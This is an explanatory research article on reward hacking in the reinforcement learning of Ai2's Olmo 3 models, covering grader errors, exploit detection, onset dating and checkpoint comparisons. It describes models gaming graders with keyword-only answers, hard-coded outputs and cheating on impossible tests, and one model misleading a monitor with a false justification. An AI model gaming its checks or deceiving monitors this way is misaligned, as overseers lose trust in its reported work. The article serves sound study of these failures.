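Ai2 used existing tests for two of its four code sources. For the other two, which supplied about 12,000 of the 23,000 programming problems, it had GPT-4.1 write the tests. GPT-4.1 rewrote each problem, wrote a solution (guided by the original solution if there was one), and then wrote test cases. Ai2 ran the solution against the tests. If the solution passed more than 80% of them, Ai2 kept the problem and deleted the tests that the solution failed.

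The rule is reasonable, because a test that a good solution fails is probably wrong. But if the solution has a bug, the rule can delete the test that caught it. In the earlier task of returning the two largest distinct values in a list, suppose GPT-4.1's solution sorts the list and takes the top two without removing duplicates, and only one of ten tests includes a repeated value. The solution passes the other nine, so the rule keeps the problem but deletes the tenth test, and the buggy program then earns full reward.

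GPT-4.1 could also misread a problem in the same way when it wrote the solution and the tests. The solution would then pass the tests, and the grader would reject programs that correctly solved the problem. In Gupta and Joshi's audit of a different kind of code task, 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote as repairs rejected the known correct solution. Ai2's check of the tests against a solution should catch many such faults, but not those that the solution shares.

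#### The Qwen3 32B judge

For chat, Ai2 uses Qwen3 32B as the judge and gives it the conversation, the model's answer and any reference answer. The judge has to write a short explanation and then give a score from 1 to 10, based on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and creativity. Ai2 also tells it in the prompt that a valid answer can differ from the reference. The judge runs with its reasoning switched off and a limit of 2,048 tokens per response, so it can't do much to check a long or technical answer.

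Language-model judges sometimes approve responses that contain no answer. In tests reported by Gupta and Joshi, the older Qwen2.5-72B approved single symbols and stock openings with no answer after them 66.8% of the time on average, and GPT-4o approved them 14.6% of the time. When researchers trained a model against a judge with this weakness, 94% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:". Ai2 uses a different judge and prompt, and an empty answer may be less likely to get full marks on a scale of 1 to 10 than on a yes-or-no verdict.

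Without a reference answer, the judge must rely on its own knowledge, so a well-written false answer is more likely to score well. The judge may also reward features unrelated to quality. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in judges. Models learned to exploit six of them, taking between 68 and 478 steps. All of Ai2's main Think runs lasted more than 478 steps.

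With judges' scores, an exploit can also gain an advantage when other answers in its group succeed. If one answer scores 0.8 because of a flattering opening and the other seven score 0.7, the first has an advantage of 0.0875. This advantage is small, but it can recur in any chat group where some answers contain flattery and others don't.

### Why false positives and false negatives have different effects

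Suppose a model solves a hard problem in one of eight attempts, and the grader wrongly rejects that answer. All eight rewards are 0, so OlmoRL discards the group and the model loses a chance to learn from the correct answer. If all eight answers are wrong and the grader accepts one, that answer gets an advantage of 0.875, and training makes the model more likely to write similar answers.

If the errors are random, the two kinds have more similar effects. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. Subtracting the group average cancels out much of the noise, and what remains of the learning signal is, on average,

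$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

times its full strength. A grader that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones leaves 70% of the signal. Even here, false positives seem to do somewhat more harm. Gupta and Joshi cite coding experiments with $J = 0.3$ in which the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for a grader without errors.

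The gap is much wider when errors follow a pattern that the model can learn. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) trained Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3-1.7B on sums with decimals, using deliberately faulty graders. One grader rejected correct answers that used a common piece of mathematical formatting. The models stopped using that formatting and eventually learned the task almost as well as with a perfect grader, though it took them longer. Another grader rejected every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, while Olmo learned to add repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models still learned to do the sums, because only correct answers could earn reward.

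False positives removed that requirement. When the grader accepted answers that were merely close, it was accepting nearly everything by about step 50. Almost every group then had identical rewards, so the models stopped improving. When the grader accepted any answer containing "Certainly", Olmo still did most of the sums properly, because it could put the word in front of a correct answer, but it stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", accuracy collapsed because Olmo learned to write something that looked like code and make up the output, which was usually wrong.

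The overall error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. Egashira and colleagues also tried a grader that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. It made fewer false positives at the start than the grader that accepted them on both sides, but training against it ended worse. They also found that rare triggers could gradually disappear if they tended to come with wrong answers. The triggers in that experiment appeared in at least 5% of answers at the start, so it provides little evidence about exploits as rare as 1 in 10,000.

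False negatives also harm training. Gupta and Joshi cite a run that ended with an average score of 51.8 when the grader made its usual false rejections and 54.5 when researchers corrected them. If a grader rejects every correct answer to some kind of question, the model can't learn to answer that kind of question. False negatives can also help exploits spread. When broken tests reject every honest program, only exploits earn reward, and Gupta and Joshi note that models start rewriting their graders most readily when reward for honest work is scarce.

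#### How accepted errors can feed their own growth

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyzes graders whose only errors are false positives. The paper calls any wrong answer that the grader accepts a hack, whether it is an honest mistake or an exploit. Let $p$ be the share of answers the grader accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The average reward is $p$, while the share of correct answers is $p(1-q)$. If $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while $q$ rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward goes up but correct answers fall from 40% to 36%.

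They then work out when $q$ grows, assuming that training follows the slope of the average reward exactly:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q}{1-q}=p(1-p)\Big[(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2\Big]$$

The vector $s_H$ is the direction in which changing the weights most quickly makes wrong answers that the grader accepts more likely. The vectors $s_G$ and $s_N$ are the corresponding directions for correct answers and for answers that the grader rejects.

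The first term in the brackets measures whether learning to give correct answers instead of rejected ones also favors wrong answers that the grader accepts. It can be positive or negative. Learning to include required keywords may make answers containing only keywords more likely, while learning to sort a list properly may make lookup tables less likely. The second term is never negative and grows with $q$. As more of the rewarded answers are wrong, more of the update comes from them, which can increase their share further.

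Correctness can still improve when a few of the accepted answers are wrong. In simulations by Moya and colleagues, it fell throughout when half of the accepted answers at the start were wrong, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and rose until the simulation ended when 10% were wrong.

Moya and colleagues also tested a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a task that required replacing digits in a sequence. The grader checked only the last two digits, and the prompt included a hint that had those two right and the rest wrong. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% of all answers were correct. The setup favored the exploit because the researchers had first trained the model on equal numbers of correct answers and copied hints.

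Wrong answers that the grader accepts can also do little damage. In Zhang's 400-step experiment with small models, training on weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points, but the models did only 0.20 points worse on new problems than models trained on much more thorough tests. The wrong programs mostly had unrelated bugs, so training had no single trick to reinforce.

The reward curve would look healthy in all of these cases. Moya and colleagues prove that no amount of data from the training run can show whether a grader is accepting wrong answers, unless it includes some other information about which answers are correct. Two runs with the same answers and rewards would have identical updates and logs, even if every accepted answer were correct in one run and half were wrong in the other. Ettinger and colleagues describe the steady rise in reward during the 7B Think run as a sign of smooth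 training. They may be right, but a model learning to exploit its graders could produce the same curve.

Checking some of the accepted answers supplies the missing information. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues audited a random quarter of them and adjusted each update to make the errors they found less likely. Models trained from the same starting point answered 95.2% of new prompts correctly with this correction, 2.2% without it, and 97.2% when the researchers audited every accepted answer. The audits in that task were always right, but that would be much harder to achieve for long programs or open-ended chat.

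## How to measure exploitation and date its first appearance

Rewards alone can't show whether a grader is accepting wrong answers, so dating an exploit requires a second verdict on the same answers. A sound procedure goes like this:

1. Audit the grader to find out which wrong answers it accepts.
2. Build a strict check that rejects those answers.
3. Sample answers from each checkpoint and score every answer with both.
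4. Read some of the answers by hand.
5. Date the onset with a rule chosen before seeing any results.

The last step is easy to skip, but someone who picks the rule after seeing the curves can place the onset almost anywhere along a gradual rise.

### Auditing the grader

Fuzzing means looking for bugs by feeding a program large numbers of odd inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* fuzzes graders for math, code and tool calls (structured requests to other software). Its fuzzer takes tasks with known answers and writes several kinds of bad answers, such as a program that prints the expected output instead of returning it, or a solution with two contradictory final answers. A lax grader and a strict one both check each answer, and the interesting cases are those that only the lax grader accepts.

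The lax graders accepted 83% of the wrong math answers and 56% of the wrong programs, but these figures mean little because the author put the bugs there on purpose. A test of math-verify, an existing open-source grader, is more informative. It accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, and all ten contained the right number but not in the required final-answer format. Some designers would call those answers correct. A grader built on SymPy rejected all 60 wrong answers and accepted all 40 correct ones, but it failed to parse 24% of the answers, compared with 10% for math-verify. A third program rejected all 80 bad tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. An audit should therefore count how many answers the grader parsed as well as how many it rejected.

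The same paper tested how quickly a simple search could find an exploit from reward alone. The search needed at most two tries in 94 of 100 math trials. But it picked from a ready-made pool that contained many exploits, while a language model may write a given exploit once in 10,000 answers or never. Auditing the grader can therefore show which loopholes exist, but it can't predict which ones a model will learn to exploit during training.

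Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict that from two measurements. One is the model's propensity, $p$, which is the share of its answers that follow a given pattern before training. The other is the judge's false-positive rate, $f$, which is the share of problems on which the judge accepts that pattern as correct. With $N$ answers per step, the pattern's exposure is

$$x = N \cdot p \cdot f,$$

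the number of rewards it should earn per step at the start. In one of their runs, the judge accepted a lone "{" on 69% of problems and the words "Thought process:" on 86%. The second flaw looks worse. But the model wrote "{" in 2.5% of its answers and "Thought process:" in only 0.7%, so with 256 answers per step the exposures were 4.3 and 1.5. The model exploited "{" first, at step 40.

Lyu and colleagues ran 36 main training runs with seven judges and 14 such patterns. Exploitation took hold in 12 runs, and in all 12 it began with the pattern that had the highest exposure. The false-positive rate alone identified the right pattern in six of the 12, and propensity alone in two. The researchers then recorded predictions before ten more runs and got nine right. In four of those runs they blocked one pattern by rule, and in three of the four, exposure correctly predicted which remaining pattern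 the model would exploit first. In the other six they chose pairs of patterns for which exposure disagreed with one of the two simpler measures, and exposure was right every time.

These are strong results, but the researchers had to plant the patterns. Their 1.5B model wrote one of the 14 patterns in 19 of 174,760 answers, so they mixed the patterns into its SFT examples. The patterns made up about a quarter of the data in the main runs and 3% to 3.8% in the six runs with pairs of patterns. Three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In three of the six runs with pairs, the other pattern later took over because the judge accepted it more often.

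All the exploitation happened on hard problems, where a rewarded exploit has a larger advantage because most other attempts fail. The training divided advantages by the standard deviation, which OlmoRL does not do. The researchers calculated that without this division, an exploit's advantage would still be about twice as large on hard problems.

An outsider could measure exposure for Olmo 3 before training anything, because the DPO checkpoint, the reinforcement learning questions, the judge and the judge's instructions are all public. The checkpoint and the questions are enough to measure the propensity. Ai2's judge gives scores between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, so the average extra reward that a pattern earns would have to replace the false-positive rate.

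### Renaming the trains

A strict check has to reject exploits that the training grader accepts, but still accept honest answers that look unusual. Helff and colleagues designed isomorphic perturbation testing as such a check for their train puzzles. It changes details that shouldn't matter to a real solution.

In an example puzzle, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. The task is to find a rule that explains the directions. A model could answer with a real rule, "a train goes east if it has a red car", or with a list, "train0 goes east, train1 goes west". The ordinary grader accepts both answers because each gives the right directions for the two trains.

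The strict check copies the puzzle and renames the trains and cars, so train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2. The colors and directions stay the same. It then applies the model's original answer to the copy, without querying the model again. The rule still works because t1 has a red car and t2 does not, but the list fails because it doesn't mention t1. An answer that passes on the original puzzle and fails on the copy counts as a shortcut.

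Public test code by lukashelff runs several kinds of answer through both checks:

| Answer | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| A train goes east if it has a red car | Pass | Pass |
| A list of the trains that go east | Pass | Fail |
| A train goes east if it has a blue car | Fail | Fail |
| A train goes east if it doesn't go west | Pass | Fail |

The last answer is a less obvious exploit that looks up each train's direction. This works with the original names because the grader's files list certain trains as westbound. The renamed version doesn't supply that fact in a form the answer can use, so no train counts as westbound and the answer wrongly labels every train eastbound. The code also runs the benchmark's own correct rules through both checks, and every rule should pass both. Any strict check needs a test like this, because a check that rejects known good answers would create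 a false gap.

Renaming also catches lists written as rules, such as "a train goes east if it contains car0_1 or car1_1", which Helff and colleagues found in an answer from GPT-5. But it only catches answers that depend on names. A model could instead list the eastbound trains by describing each one's colors and lengths and joining the descriptions with "or", and that answer would still pass after the renaming. The method also works only on tasks with details that a solution should ignore, and Helff and colleagues tested it only on train puzzles.

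### Hidden tests, impossible tasks and planted loopholes

For code, the usual strict check is a set of hidden tests. These catch programs that only look up the expected answers, but fail programs with ordinary bugs too. They can also miss cheating when the program is correct. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) train models that can write the function that runs their tests. They count an answer as an exploit if that function would pass a worthless program, even when the model's own program is correct and would pass hidden tests.

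*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests, a language-model judge and a detector for edited test files, checking all three against human review. The judge did very well on clear cases, and hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

Another approach is to make honest success impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes existing coding tasks and changes the tests so that they contradict the task description. In one task, the correct result for one input is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The instructions tell the model to follow the description, so any program that passes has cheated. The benchmark has 103 tasks from LiveCodeBench (short programming problems) and 349 from SWE-bench (repairs to real software projects), each with two kinds of alteration. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong et al. ran the known good repair and the unrepaired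 code against the new tests. If either passed, they dropped the altered test, which removed 8.8% of one kind and 3.4% of the other. They had no standard solutions for the LiveCodeBench tasks, so they couldn't check those.

The pass rate on such tasks depends heavily on the setup. With a single altered test, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of LiveCodeBench tasks. On LiveCodeBench tasks with two contradictory tests, changing the instructions cut its cheating rate from 92% to 1%. Hiding the tests reduced cheating on SWE-bench to nearly zero. Rates from two checkpoints are therefore comparable only if the instructions, the tasks and the model's access to the tests are identical.

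A rise in cheating at a later checkpoint might reflect better programming skill, because the model can now pull off a trick that an earlier checkpoint tried and botched. Passing an impossible task also shows what a model does when tests and instructions conflict, which may never have come up in its training. ImpossibleBench is better suited to testing whether a habit of cheating has spread than whether a model exploits the grader it trained against.

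A third kind of check is to plant a loophole and record whether the model uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) adds a simulated file system to text-based games such as Wordle. One file contains the solution, for example, and another contains a bug in the game's code. The program that runs the game flags the model whenever it opens the solution or uses the bug, so no person or language model has to judge. Across 12 models, the average exploitation rate ranged from 8.5% to 28.5%. The rate depended heavily on the kind of loophole. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution but exploited bugs in 28% of trials.

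This approach misses loopholes the designers didn't think of, which are often the ones that matter in training. It also gives the same flag to a model that opens every file out of thoroughness as to one that copies the answer. The rates are per trial of three games, so they will be higher than rates per game. The model must be able to use files, so the method suits an agent like DR Tulu 2 better than a model trained only on sums.

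The effect of difficulty also differed between the two benchmarks. Most models in the games exploited loopholes more as the game got harder, while Zhong and colleagues saw more cheating on impossible versions of easy tasks. Perhaps a model needs to understand a codebase before it can cheat on its tests. A study that uses harder questions for later checkpoints could create a false rise in exploitation or hide a real one.

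### The hacking gap

Let $R_i$ be the training grader's score for answer $i$, and $S_i$ the strict check's score for the same answer on the same scale. With $N$ answers sampled at checkpoint $t$, the hacking gap is

$$G(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(R_i-S_i).$$

When every score is 0 or 1, the gap equals the share of answers that only the grader accepts minus the share that only the strict check accepts, so the two shares can cancel out. If 80 of 1,000 answers pass only the grader and 50 pass only the strict check (perhaps because the grader rejects "0.5" for "1/2"), the gap is 3 percentage points, even though up to 8% of the answers could be exploits. Reporting both shares alongside the gap is safer.

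Both checks should score the same answers because this removes most of the noise. Suppose the grader accepts 60% of answers, and 1% of all answers are exploits that only the strict check rejects. If each check scored its own sample of 1,000 answers, the gap between their acceptance rates would have a standard error (its typical chance variation) of about 2.2 points, more than twice the 1-point effect. If both scored the same 1,000 answers, the standard error would be about 0.3 points.

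The size of a gap also depends on the scale of the reward. Helff and colleagues' largest training gap was about 3.5 with a maximum reward of 10, which is equivalent to about 0.35 with a maximum of 1.

### Reading the answers

Someone then has to read the answers on which the checks disagree, since these include ordinary bugs and the strict check's mistakes. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers are correct and the strict check wrongly rejects 2% of them, or 12 answers. If there are also ten exploits, reading 22 answers is enough to separate the exploits from the correct answers. Reading some answers that both checks accept is also worthwhile, because it is the only way to discover an exploit that passes both.

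Whoever reads the answers shouldn't know which checkpoint each one came from. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained models against a judge they had biased, for example toward answers containing self-praise. Five of them then read 120 answers in random order, without seeing the training step or the reward, and marked the shortcut as absent, emerging or dominant. All five agreed on 85 answers, and on 34 of the other 35 their marks differed by only one level. Readers can evidently recognize an established exploit but find it harder to agree on when one is just starting, which matters most for dating the onset.

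Language models can check far more answers than people can, but they miss some cheating. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, language models used as monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on the short programming problems but only 42–65% on the software repairs. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code to match an impossible test and misled the monitor by saying the code preserved "backward compatibility". If training made a model better at such excuses, the measured rate of cheating could fall while the true rate rose.

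The readers should also count each kind of bad answer separately. In one of Deng and colleagues' settings, the model could see some of the tests. Among answers that passed only those tests, incorrect attempts were fairly common at first and clear hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated. A single combined count would have started fairly high and hidden the shift to hard-coding.

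### How many answers per checkpoint

Finding no exploits in a sample doesn't mean that there are none. If a model exploits its grader in a share $p$ of its answers, the chance that $n$ independent answers contain no exploit is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with an empty sample at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

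For 1,000 answers, that is about 0.3%.

| Answers with no exploit | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 4,000 | 0.075% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The calculation behind the table also gives the number of answers needed to detect a given rate of exploitation. If the true rate is 1%, a researcher needs 299 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one exploit. If it is 1 in 10,000, the researcher needs about 30,000. Olmo 3's reasoning models average more than 10,000 tokens per answer, so testing a single checkpoint at that rate would take some 300 million tokens.

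A single exploit doesn't show that the rate has risen. Suppose the model already exploits its grader in 0.2% of answers before reinforcement learning, and the researcher wants to know when the rate reaches 1%. In 1,000 answers, the expected count would rise from 2 to 10. A reasonable rule is to raise an alarm at six or more exploits, which would happen 1.7% of the time at the old rate and 93% of the time at the new one. About 300 answers are enough to see a 1% exploit at least once, but dating its rise takes closer to 1,000 per checkpoint.

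The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of checkpoints. With 30 checkpoints and no real change, the chance of at least one alarm is about 40%. Requiring alarms at two checkpoints in a row lowers the chance to below 1%.

All of this assumes that the answers are independent, which they often aren't. If a model exploits one question, it will probably exploit the same question again, so 1,000 answers to 1,000 questions give more information than eight answers each to 125 questions. With a correlation of 0.3 between answers to the same question, the second sample gives only as much information as about 320 independent answers. The sample with fewer questions could also miss an exploit altogether. Lyu and colleagues estimated propensities from 4,000 answers to 250 problems. If an exploit worked on only one problem in 500, about 60% of sets that size would contain no problem where it worked,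 however many times the model answered each one.

Researchers can measure very rare exploits with importance sampling, which makes the model more likely to produce them and then corrects for the increase. EleutherAI, a research group, fine-tunes a copy of the model on examples of exploits, has the copy write some reasoning, and lets the original model continue from there. Each exploit is then weighted in proportion to how likely the original model was to write that reasoning. This method can find exploits that ordinary sampling would miss, but early in training it underestimates their absolute rate by orders of magnitude. It is therefore poorly suited to deciding whether a rate has crossed a fixed threshold.

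### The onset rule

Let $e(t)$ be the share of answers at checkpoint $t$ that are exploits, after any corrections from reading. Number the checkpoints $t_0, t_1, t_2$ and so on, with $t_0$ the model that enters reinforcement learning. For a threshold $\tau$, the onset is

$$T=\min\{\,t_k : e(t_k)-e(t_0)\ge\tau \ \text{ and }\ e(t_{k+1})-e(t_0)\ge\tau\,\}.$$

Lyu and colleagues use this rule with a threshold of 5 percentage points. They test the model on 200 answers every 10 steps, so the rule requires ten more exploits than at the start in two consecutive tests. Subtracting the starting rate keeps the grader's original mistakes from counting as something the model learned. But it also hides exploits that came from SFT, so the starting rate should appear beside the onset.

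Other researchers use much higher thresholds. Deng and colleagues date the onset to the first step at which half of the answers are exploits. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) counts a model as reward hacking when its exploits outnumber its correct answers, or when its accuracy falls below half the base model's. By that standard, a model with 60% correct answers and 20% exploits isn't reward hacking. These rules work well for deciding whether a run has gone wrong, but they give a date long after the exploit began to spread.

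No single threshold is obviously right, so it makes sense to try several and report the range. Wang and colleagues require two signals to be high at the same time: the gap between the biased and clean scores, and the share of top-scoring answers that contain the shortcut. They average both signals over five steps and apply 12 pairs of thresholds chosen in advance. They take the most common result as the onset and use the earliest and latest results as its range. For a judge that favored certain closing phrases in medical answers, the range was steps 91 to 95. For a judge that favored a particular three-part format, the exploit spread so gradually that the range was steps 301 to 443, and a single date would be misleading.

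Widely spaced checkpoints make the date of onset more uncertain, and skipping some of them adds to the uncertainty. To save computing time, *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) tests a checkpoint only when its reward is at least 0.05 higher than the last tested checkpoint's. This is sensible for comparing models at different levels of reward, but risky for finding an onset. If an exploit replaces honest answers that already earned full reward, the reward stays the same, so the method could skip the checkpoints where the exploit spread.

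The onset also varies between repeated runs. Deng and colleagues did 325 runs and compared the median onset of five runs with that of five others using the same recipe. The two medians differed by 24% on average. A simulator they fitted to ten runs of a smaller model did better, with an error of 11%. They also found that a model which starts with more exploits doesn't always reach the halfway mark sooner. Lyu and colleagues found that higher exposure meant an earlier onset, but they kept the training recipe almost constant. Deng and colleagues changed the order of the questions, the number of attempts and the learning rate, all of which moved the onset.

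### First exploit, first rise, first sign in the reward

A model usually writes its first exploit well before the onset. In Lyu and colleagues' run with the lone "{", about six of the 256 answers in the first step would have contained it, but the sustained rise came at step 40. Across their main runs, the model had been rewarded for a pattern between 234 and 804 times by the time the pattern met the onset rule. The researchers had made those patterns common on purpose, whereas a natural exploit could first appear hundreds of steps into a run. Ai2 hasn't released the answers from Olmo 3's training, so a researcher who wants to date the first exploit has to start a new run from a checkpoint and save every answer, and the date will apply only to that new run.

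Saved checkpoints can show when exploitation starts a sustained rise. That date is the best one to compare across graders because it depends less on a single lucky answer.

The reward curve may not show an exploit until long after it first appears. Suppose 60% of answers earn reward and each step has 512 answers. Chance alone moves the average by about 2 points from one step to the next, and by more when answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together. An exploit that adds 1 point would be too small to see. Averaging over 50 steps reduces the noise to about 0.3 points, which would be enough to detect the exploit if nothing else were changing. But honest improvement also raises the reward, and the curve doesn't separate the two. If the exploit mostly replaces correct answers, the curve may never show it.

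## Comparing the released checkpoints

Anyone can give Ai2's released models the same questions and compare their answers, which costs far less than training. Ai2's benchmark scores are a good place to start because they already cover most training stages. They show several signs of over-optimization, in which the training reward keeps rising while the model gets worse in other ways. Exploits can cause this, but so can ordinary narrowing, in which a model improves at the tasks it is trained on and loses some ability at others.

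### Keywords and nothing else

The clearest examples come from test runs for Tülu 3. Lambert and colleagues trained models on requests with checkable constraints, using several weights for the KL penalty. They show five answers from a run with a weight of 0.01. Each request is for the length of a pen in centimeters, with an added constraint. When the constraint was to include the words "timberlike" and "unconnectedly", the model wrote those two words and stopped. When the constraint was to use the letter e 14 times, the model wrote fourteen e's separated by commas. Both answers ignore the request, so they are exploits.

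With the stronger penalty, a weight of 0.1, the model estimated the pen at 15 to 20 centimeters and worked the two odd words into its answer. But this penalty didn't prevent every exploit. When asked for five paragraphs with dividers between them, both models wrote only "Paragraph 1", "Paragraph 2" and so on.

Lambert and colleagues also report that, in runs on school mathematics, models that moved further from their starting point usually had lower average scores across all benchmarks. In one set of these runs, however, the model that had moved furthest had the highest average. *IFDECORATOR* (2025), a paper on training models to follow instructions, describes Tülu 3's over-optimization as reward hacking. That description fits the keyword answers, but the mathematics grader rarely accepts a wrong number, so the falling averages look more like narrowing, where a model loses other skills as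 it trains on one task.

The released Tülu 3 8B shows little of either problem. Ai2 tested a checkpoint every 100 steps and chose one that did well on both competition mathematics and IFEval, a benchmark with 25 types of checkable constraint. Some runs reached 84.8% on IFEval but tended to do worse elsewhere, and Ai2 released a model that scored 82.4%. Choosing a checkpoint this way may have hidden some exploits, as it may have with the Olmo 3 Instruct models.

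### More training on constraints

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) took this kind of training much further. They started from the Tülu 3 8B DPO checkpoint, put several constraints in each request, and rewarded the model only for satisfying them. They tested the trained model on IFEval and on their own benchmark, IFBench, which has 58 types of constraint not used in training. They also used AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares the trained model's answers to ordinary requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

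| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 |
| Released Tülu 3 8B | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 87.6 |
| DPO model after training on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 |

The rise on IFBench shows that the model became better at following constraints in general, not only the ones it had practiced. But some of the learning was specific to the number ranges used in training. When the researchers trained a model on one range (at most 20 to 40 sentences, say) and tested it on another (at most 1 to 20), it did worse than a model trained on the tested range.

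The 12-point fall on AlpacaEval is harder to classify. Scores for mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one or two points, so the model kept most of its general ability. Pyatkin and colleagues observe that models trained this way tend to put the constraint ahead of the task. They give the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. No good recipe can meet that constraint, so a model that sacrifices the recipe has arguably done what the user asked. But most AlpacaEval requests contain no such conflict, so the lower score suggests that the model had begun to neglect the task in ordinary chat too, although confirming this would require reading the answers.

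### Does mixing tasks prevent it?

Ettinger and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they trained the 7B Think model's SFT checkpoint on constraints alone. Higher IFEval scores went with lower AlpacaEval scores. Training it on all four kinds of task produced about the same IFEval score and kept its AlpacaEval score high. They credit the chat judge's scores for the difference.

The mixed run also earned less training reward on each kind of task than runs on that task alone, yet it did as well or better on the benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that mixing prevents some reward hacking, which is plausible because exploits would raise the training reward without raising benchmark scores. But only about 29% of the questions in Ai2's final mix involve constraints, so at any given step a mixed run has had much less practice with them, which would also lower its reward. Strictly checking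 answers from both runs would show which explanation is right.

The scores of the released models are less reassuring than this experiment.

| Model | Benchmark | SFT | DPO | RL | Longer RL (Olmo 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 | – |
| | AlpacaEval | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 | – |
| Think 32B | IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| | AlpacaEval | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
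| Instruct 7B | IFEval | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 | – |
| | AlpacaEval | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 | – |
| Instruct 32B | IFEval | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 | – |
| | AlpacaEval | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 | – |

AlpacaEval scores fell during reinforcement learning in three of the four models, even though all four trained on mixed tasks. The 32B Think model's score fell 4.4 points by the first release and another 5.1 in the longer run. Scores typically vary by about 1.2 points when Ai2 repeats the test on the same model, so chance is unlikely to explain the larger falls.

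Even so, the drops don't show that the models were exploiting a grader. DPO had raised the AlpacaEval scores by 7 to 28 points, and part of that gain may have come from a style that AlpacaEval's judge scores highly. Reinforcement learning may have removed some of that style without making the answers less useful.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* provides more direct evidence because its researchers scored the same answers for constraints and for quality. They compared three Olmo 3 models with their DPO checkpoints on IFBench. In all three pairs, the model met more constraints after reinforcement learning but answered the underlying requests less well. They also calculated how likely the DPO checkpoint was to write each answer when given the request without the constraint. That likelihood fell too, so the answers had become less like normal replies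 to the request.

An average quality score still combines exploits with honest compromises, such as a letter that may be poor because it had to be under 50 words. To separate the two, a researcher could also have each checkpoint answer the request without the constraint, as the study did for several leading models. DeepSeek V4 Pro's explanation in reply to one unconstrained request scored 9.33 out of 10. When the request also called for exactly five numbers, the model answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and scored 2.00. This answer is an exploit because the constraint left plenty of room for an explanation. Counting such cases at each Olmo 3 stage would give an exploit rate instead of a general decline in quality.

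### Thirteen shortcuts

To count exploits directly, Helff and colleagues gave finished models 1,000 of their train puzzles, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. They took one answer per puzzle and used the renaming test to find shortcuts.

| Model | Solved: basic | Solved: easy | Solved: medium | Solved: hard | Shortcuts (basic, easy, medium, hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 30% | 15% | 1% | 0% | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
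| Olmo 3 32B | 99% | 68% | 11% | 2% | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 81% | 60% | 11% | 2% | 2, 1, 3, 7 |

Olmo 3.1 took shortcuts in 13 answers, or 1.3% of its total. On the 250 hard puzzles, it took seven shortcuts and properly solved only about five puzzles, so more than half of the answers that the ordinary grader would accept were exploits.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two 32B models. If both were equally prone to shortcuts, each of the 13 would be as likely to come from one as from the other. The probability that all 13 would come from the same model is

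$$2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{13}\approx 0.0002.$$

This treats the shortcuts as independent. It also tests only whether the models differ, not why.

Helff and colleagues conclude that extended reinforcement learning led the model to discover the shortcuts and reinforced them. Longer training is the obvious explanation, since the models come from steps 750 and 2,300 of the same run. In the 21 days between those steps, the model trained on about 1.6 million more answers. But several details make this conclusion less certain.

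The researchers also make the broader claim that models trained with RLVR, including Olmo 3, consistently take shortcuts while other models don't. Their own results contradict this. Olmo 3 7B and 32B were both trained with RLVR, and neither took a shortcut in 1,000 puzzles, which suggests that the true rate is below 0.3% for each. Apart from Olmo 3.1, the evidence for the claim comes from OpenAI's GPT-5 models, and the researchers could only presume how OpenAI trained those. The results fit the weaker claim that long RLVR training can lead to shortcuts.

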